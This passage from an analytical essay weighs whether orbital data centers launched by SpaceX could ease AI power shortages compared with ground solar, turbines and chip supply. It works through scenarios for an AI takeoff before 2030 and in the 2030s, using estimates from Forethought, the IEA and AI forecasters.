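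Supplying 5 gigawatts on the ground from solar and batteries alone looks possible. Forethought estimates that it would take about 23 gigawatts of panels, 400 gigawatt-hours of batteries and 250 to 500 square kilometers of land. The batteries would take two or three months of current world production, and the world installs many times that capacity of panels every year. All of this equipment is already in mass production, whereas the orbital version needs 1,400 flights of a rocket that SpaceX has never reused in its current form.

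Other estimates suggest that the shortage could last. According to SpaceX, US electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025. The US generates around 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, so 3% growth adds about 15 gigawatts of constant supply each year, which data centers have to share with every other new customer. An industry tracker cited by Forethought found that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of US data center projects by mid-2025. At $11 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, depending on whether the $98 billion includes chips, that is roughly 2 to 9 gigawatts. The votes against data centers in the 2026 midterms, which CBS News reported, will probably block or delay more projects.

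Even so, Forethought concludes that none of these limits are binding yet, because companies can go off-grid at extra cost and turbine makers can expand. Power will most likely stay scarce and expensive for several years, until the shortage eases around 2030 as new turbine factories open and today's connection requests reach the front of the queue. Orbital capacity might only be starting to grow by then.

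### Whether chips run out first

Orbit can't add to the supply of chips, so the amount of computing that companies can switch on in a year is the smaller of two quantities:

new computing = the smaller of (power for which chips are available) and (new ground power + new orbital power)

If factories make enough chips in a year to use 40 gigawatts, but companies can find only 35 gigawatts on the ground, orbit could put the other 5 gigawatts of chips to work. If the ground could supply 45 gigawatts, each chip launched would be one fewer on the ground, so orbit would add no computing.

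A gigawatt of Starmind satellites would carry about 600,000 chips, and Musk's 100 gigawatts a year would need 60 million. The IEA forecasts that data centers worldwide will add about 30 gigawatts a year, so chipmakers would have to make more than three times as many chips for orbit as for the ground.

Forethought expects chip production, not the number of launches, to be the limit by the time Starship is ready. SpaceX seems worried about this too. It lists chip manufacturing, data centers and power as the main physical limits on AI, and started the Terafab project with Tesla partly to avoid chip shortages. Terafab's long-term goal is a terawatt of computing hardware a year, but SpaceX says the partners haven't yet agreed on specific projects, schedules or spending. A new chip factory usually takes several years to build and equip, so Terafab is unlikely to supply many chips for orbit before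 the 2030s.

A chip shortage would also make orbit less attractive, because a company with too few chips would be reluctant to put them where it can't repair them.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

A takeoff would probably begin when AI systems can do most of the work of AI research. Forecasts of when that will happen differ by decades.

AI companies expect AI to automate AI research soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026). OpenAI's date is a target, and both companies benefit from seeming close to automating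 AI research.

Outside forecasters are more cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) in 2047. Both dates assume it arrives before 2100. The institute asked about AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is much harder than automating AI research, so a takeoff could start well before either date. In July 2026, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus, which asks about a less demanding kind of general AI, was October 2032.

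A takeoff on the AI companies' timelines would come before orbital data centers had significant capacity, but on outside forecasters' timelines it could come years after the data centers had succeeded or failed as an ordinary business.

### A takeoff before 2030

Suppose AI research becomes largely automated in 2028, and SpaceX starts launching Starminds that January, using all 145 approved launches for them and none for Starlink. It would have 2.6 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2029 if the satellites weigh 17 kilograms per kilowatt, or 1.1 gigawatts if they weigh 41. Both figures assume full loads from the first flight and a booster that SpaceX can reuse about ten times.

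Demand would also rise much faster than the IEA expects. The power used by the largest training runs is already growing about 2.2-fold a year, according to van Berkel. If AI data centers drew 60 gigawatts when the takeoff began and companies wanted to double that within a year, the 2.6 gigawatts that SpaceX would have taken two years to launch would cover about 4% of the increase.

More money wouldn't help much in the short run. Companies would pay almost any price for launches, but SpaceX would still need to learn by flying the same rocket many times. A government in a hurry could lift the FAA limit within weeks, but the factory would still make only 13 boosters a year until SpaceX expanded it.

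In this case, the extra power would have to come from the ground. Companies could install turbines and batteries on site, take over data centers that now do other work, and replace old chips with new ones that do several times as much computing per watt. Orbital data centers would relieve the grid of at most a few gigawatts, and probably much less than one.

### A takeoff in the 2030s

A later takeoff would give orbital capacity time to grow first. The table starts from Forethought's slow scenario and assumes, for illustration, that launches double every year after 2031. The third column continues the IEA's 16% yearly growth from 240 gigawatts of total capacity in 2030.

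| Year | Launches, at 41 kg per kW | New capacity worldwide | New capacity in orbit | Orbit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 1,095 | 38 GW | 4 GW | 10% |
| 2032 | 2,190 | 45 GW | 8 GW | 18% |
| 2033 | 4,380 | 52 GW | 16 GW | 31% |
| 2034 | 8,760 | 60 GW | 32 GW | 53% |

By the end of 2034, orbital data centers would have about 60 gigawatts of capacity, and SpaceX would be launching a Starship every hour. This fits Forethought's view that space could house much or even most of the new computing built during the 2030s. Lighter satellites would need far fewer launches. At 17 kilograms per kilowatt, the 2034 total would take about 3,600 flights.

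Orbital data centers could meet much more of the demand if the takeoff started later. If it started in 2031 and AI companies wanted an extra 100 gigawatts within a year, orbit's 4 gigawatts would cover 4% of that. If it started in 2035, orbit would already have 60 gigawatts, and the factories and launch sites supplying it could add over 30 more each year. That still wouldn't keep up if demand doubled every year, but it would spare the grid a load as large as a big country's.

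The hard part is reaching 60 gigawatts before the takeoff. Nobody would launch that much just in case of a takeoff, so orbital data centers would first have to compete with ground ones on price for ordinary customers. For most satellite designs, that means a launch cost of $100 to $300 per kilogram. If orbit stayed more expensive than the ground, there would be little more capacity in orbit for a takeoff in 2035 than for one in 2030.

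Ground power might not be scarce by then either. Turbine makers would have had a decade to expand, and projects that joined the grid connection queue in 2026 would have had power for years. A takeoff could bring the shortage back, since grid operators don't plan for demand that doubles in a year, but suppliers of ground power equipment would start with more spare factory capacity than they have today.

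Most of the relief from power limits on the ground would go to SpaceX, which owns both the rockets and xAI and would probably serve its own AI business first. Other AI companies would benefit indirectly, because SpaceX would need fewer turbines and grid connections, leaving more for them.

### If AI speeds up rocket and satellite production

Both earlier cases assume that people build rockets at the speed they do now. In a takeoff, AI systems could help by designing parts, running simulations, writing flight software, planning factories and preparing licence applications. If they could also control capable robots, they could do much of the building.

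Test flights would be harder to speed up. AI could study the data from a flight overnight instead of over several weeks, but SpaceX would still have to fly the rocket, bring it back and see what broke. Engineers would also have to wait five years to see how a chip or a radiator ages over that time, although they could launch the satellites sooner and accept the risk.

If AI made every step after 2028 three times as fast, Forethought's slow scenario would reach its 2031 launch rate around the end of 2029. With satellites that weigh 41 kilograms per kilowatt, that rate would put 4 gigawatts into orbit a year. Musk's 10,000 launches a year would add 37 gigawatts, more capacity than the whole world is now expected to add annually.

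But AI would also speed up work on the ground, where some of the delays seem easier for it to remove. Much of the wait for a grid connection is spent on studies of whether the lines can carry the load, and these are mostly simulations. If a five-year wait is half studies and negotiation and half construction, and AI cut the first half to a few months and the second by a third, the wait would fall to about two years.

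Robots that can assemble satellites could also install solar panels and battery containers in a desert, and that equipment is simpler and doesn't have to survive a launch. For each kilowatt of constant power, Forethought's estimates imply 4.6 kilowatts of panels and 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries on the ground, against about 1.6 kilowatts of panels in orbit. The ground system needs more equipment, but many companies already mass-produce most of it, while the orbital system depends on rockets from one company.

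AI would therefore probably help data centers on the ground at least as much as orbital ones at first. Orbit could gain an advantage later, when the easy sites on the ground ran out. A terawatt of off-grid solar data centers would cover 50,000 to 100,000 square kilometers, up to about the area of Portugal. Deserts have room for that, but AI can't make people nearby agree to it, and opposition would probably grow with each new site. Satellites avoid most of that opposition, though regulators might limit launches as the pollution and debris increased.

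Chip supply could again determine how fast orbital capacity grows. If AI sped up power construction more than the construction of chip factories, which are among the most complicated plants to build, companies would have enough power on the ground for every chip and no reason to launch any. If AI helped chipmakers more, companies would have more chips than they could power on the ground, and orbital data centers would relieve the grid most. Even then, SpaceX would have to be flying its rockets routinely before that surplus began.
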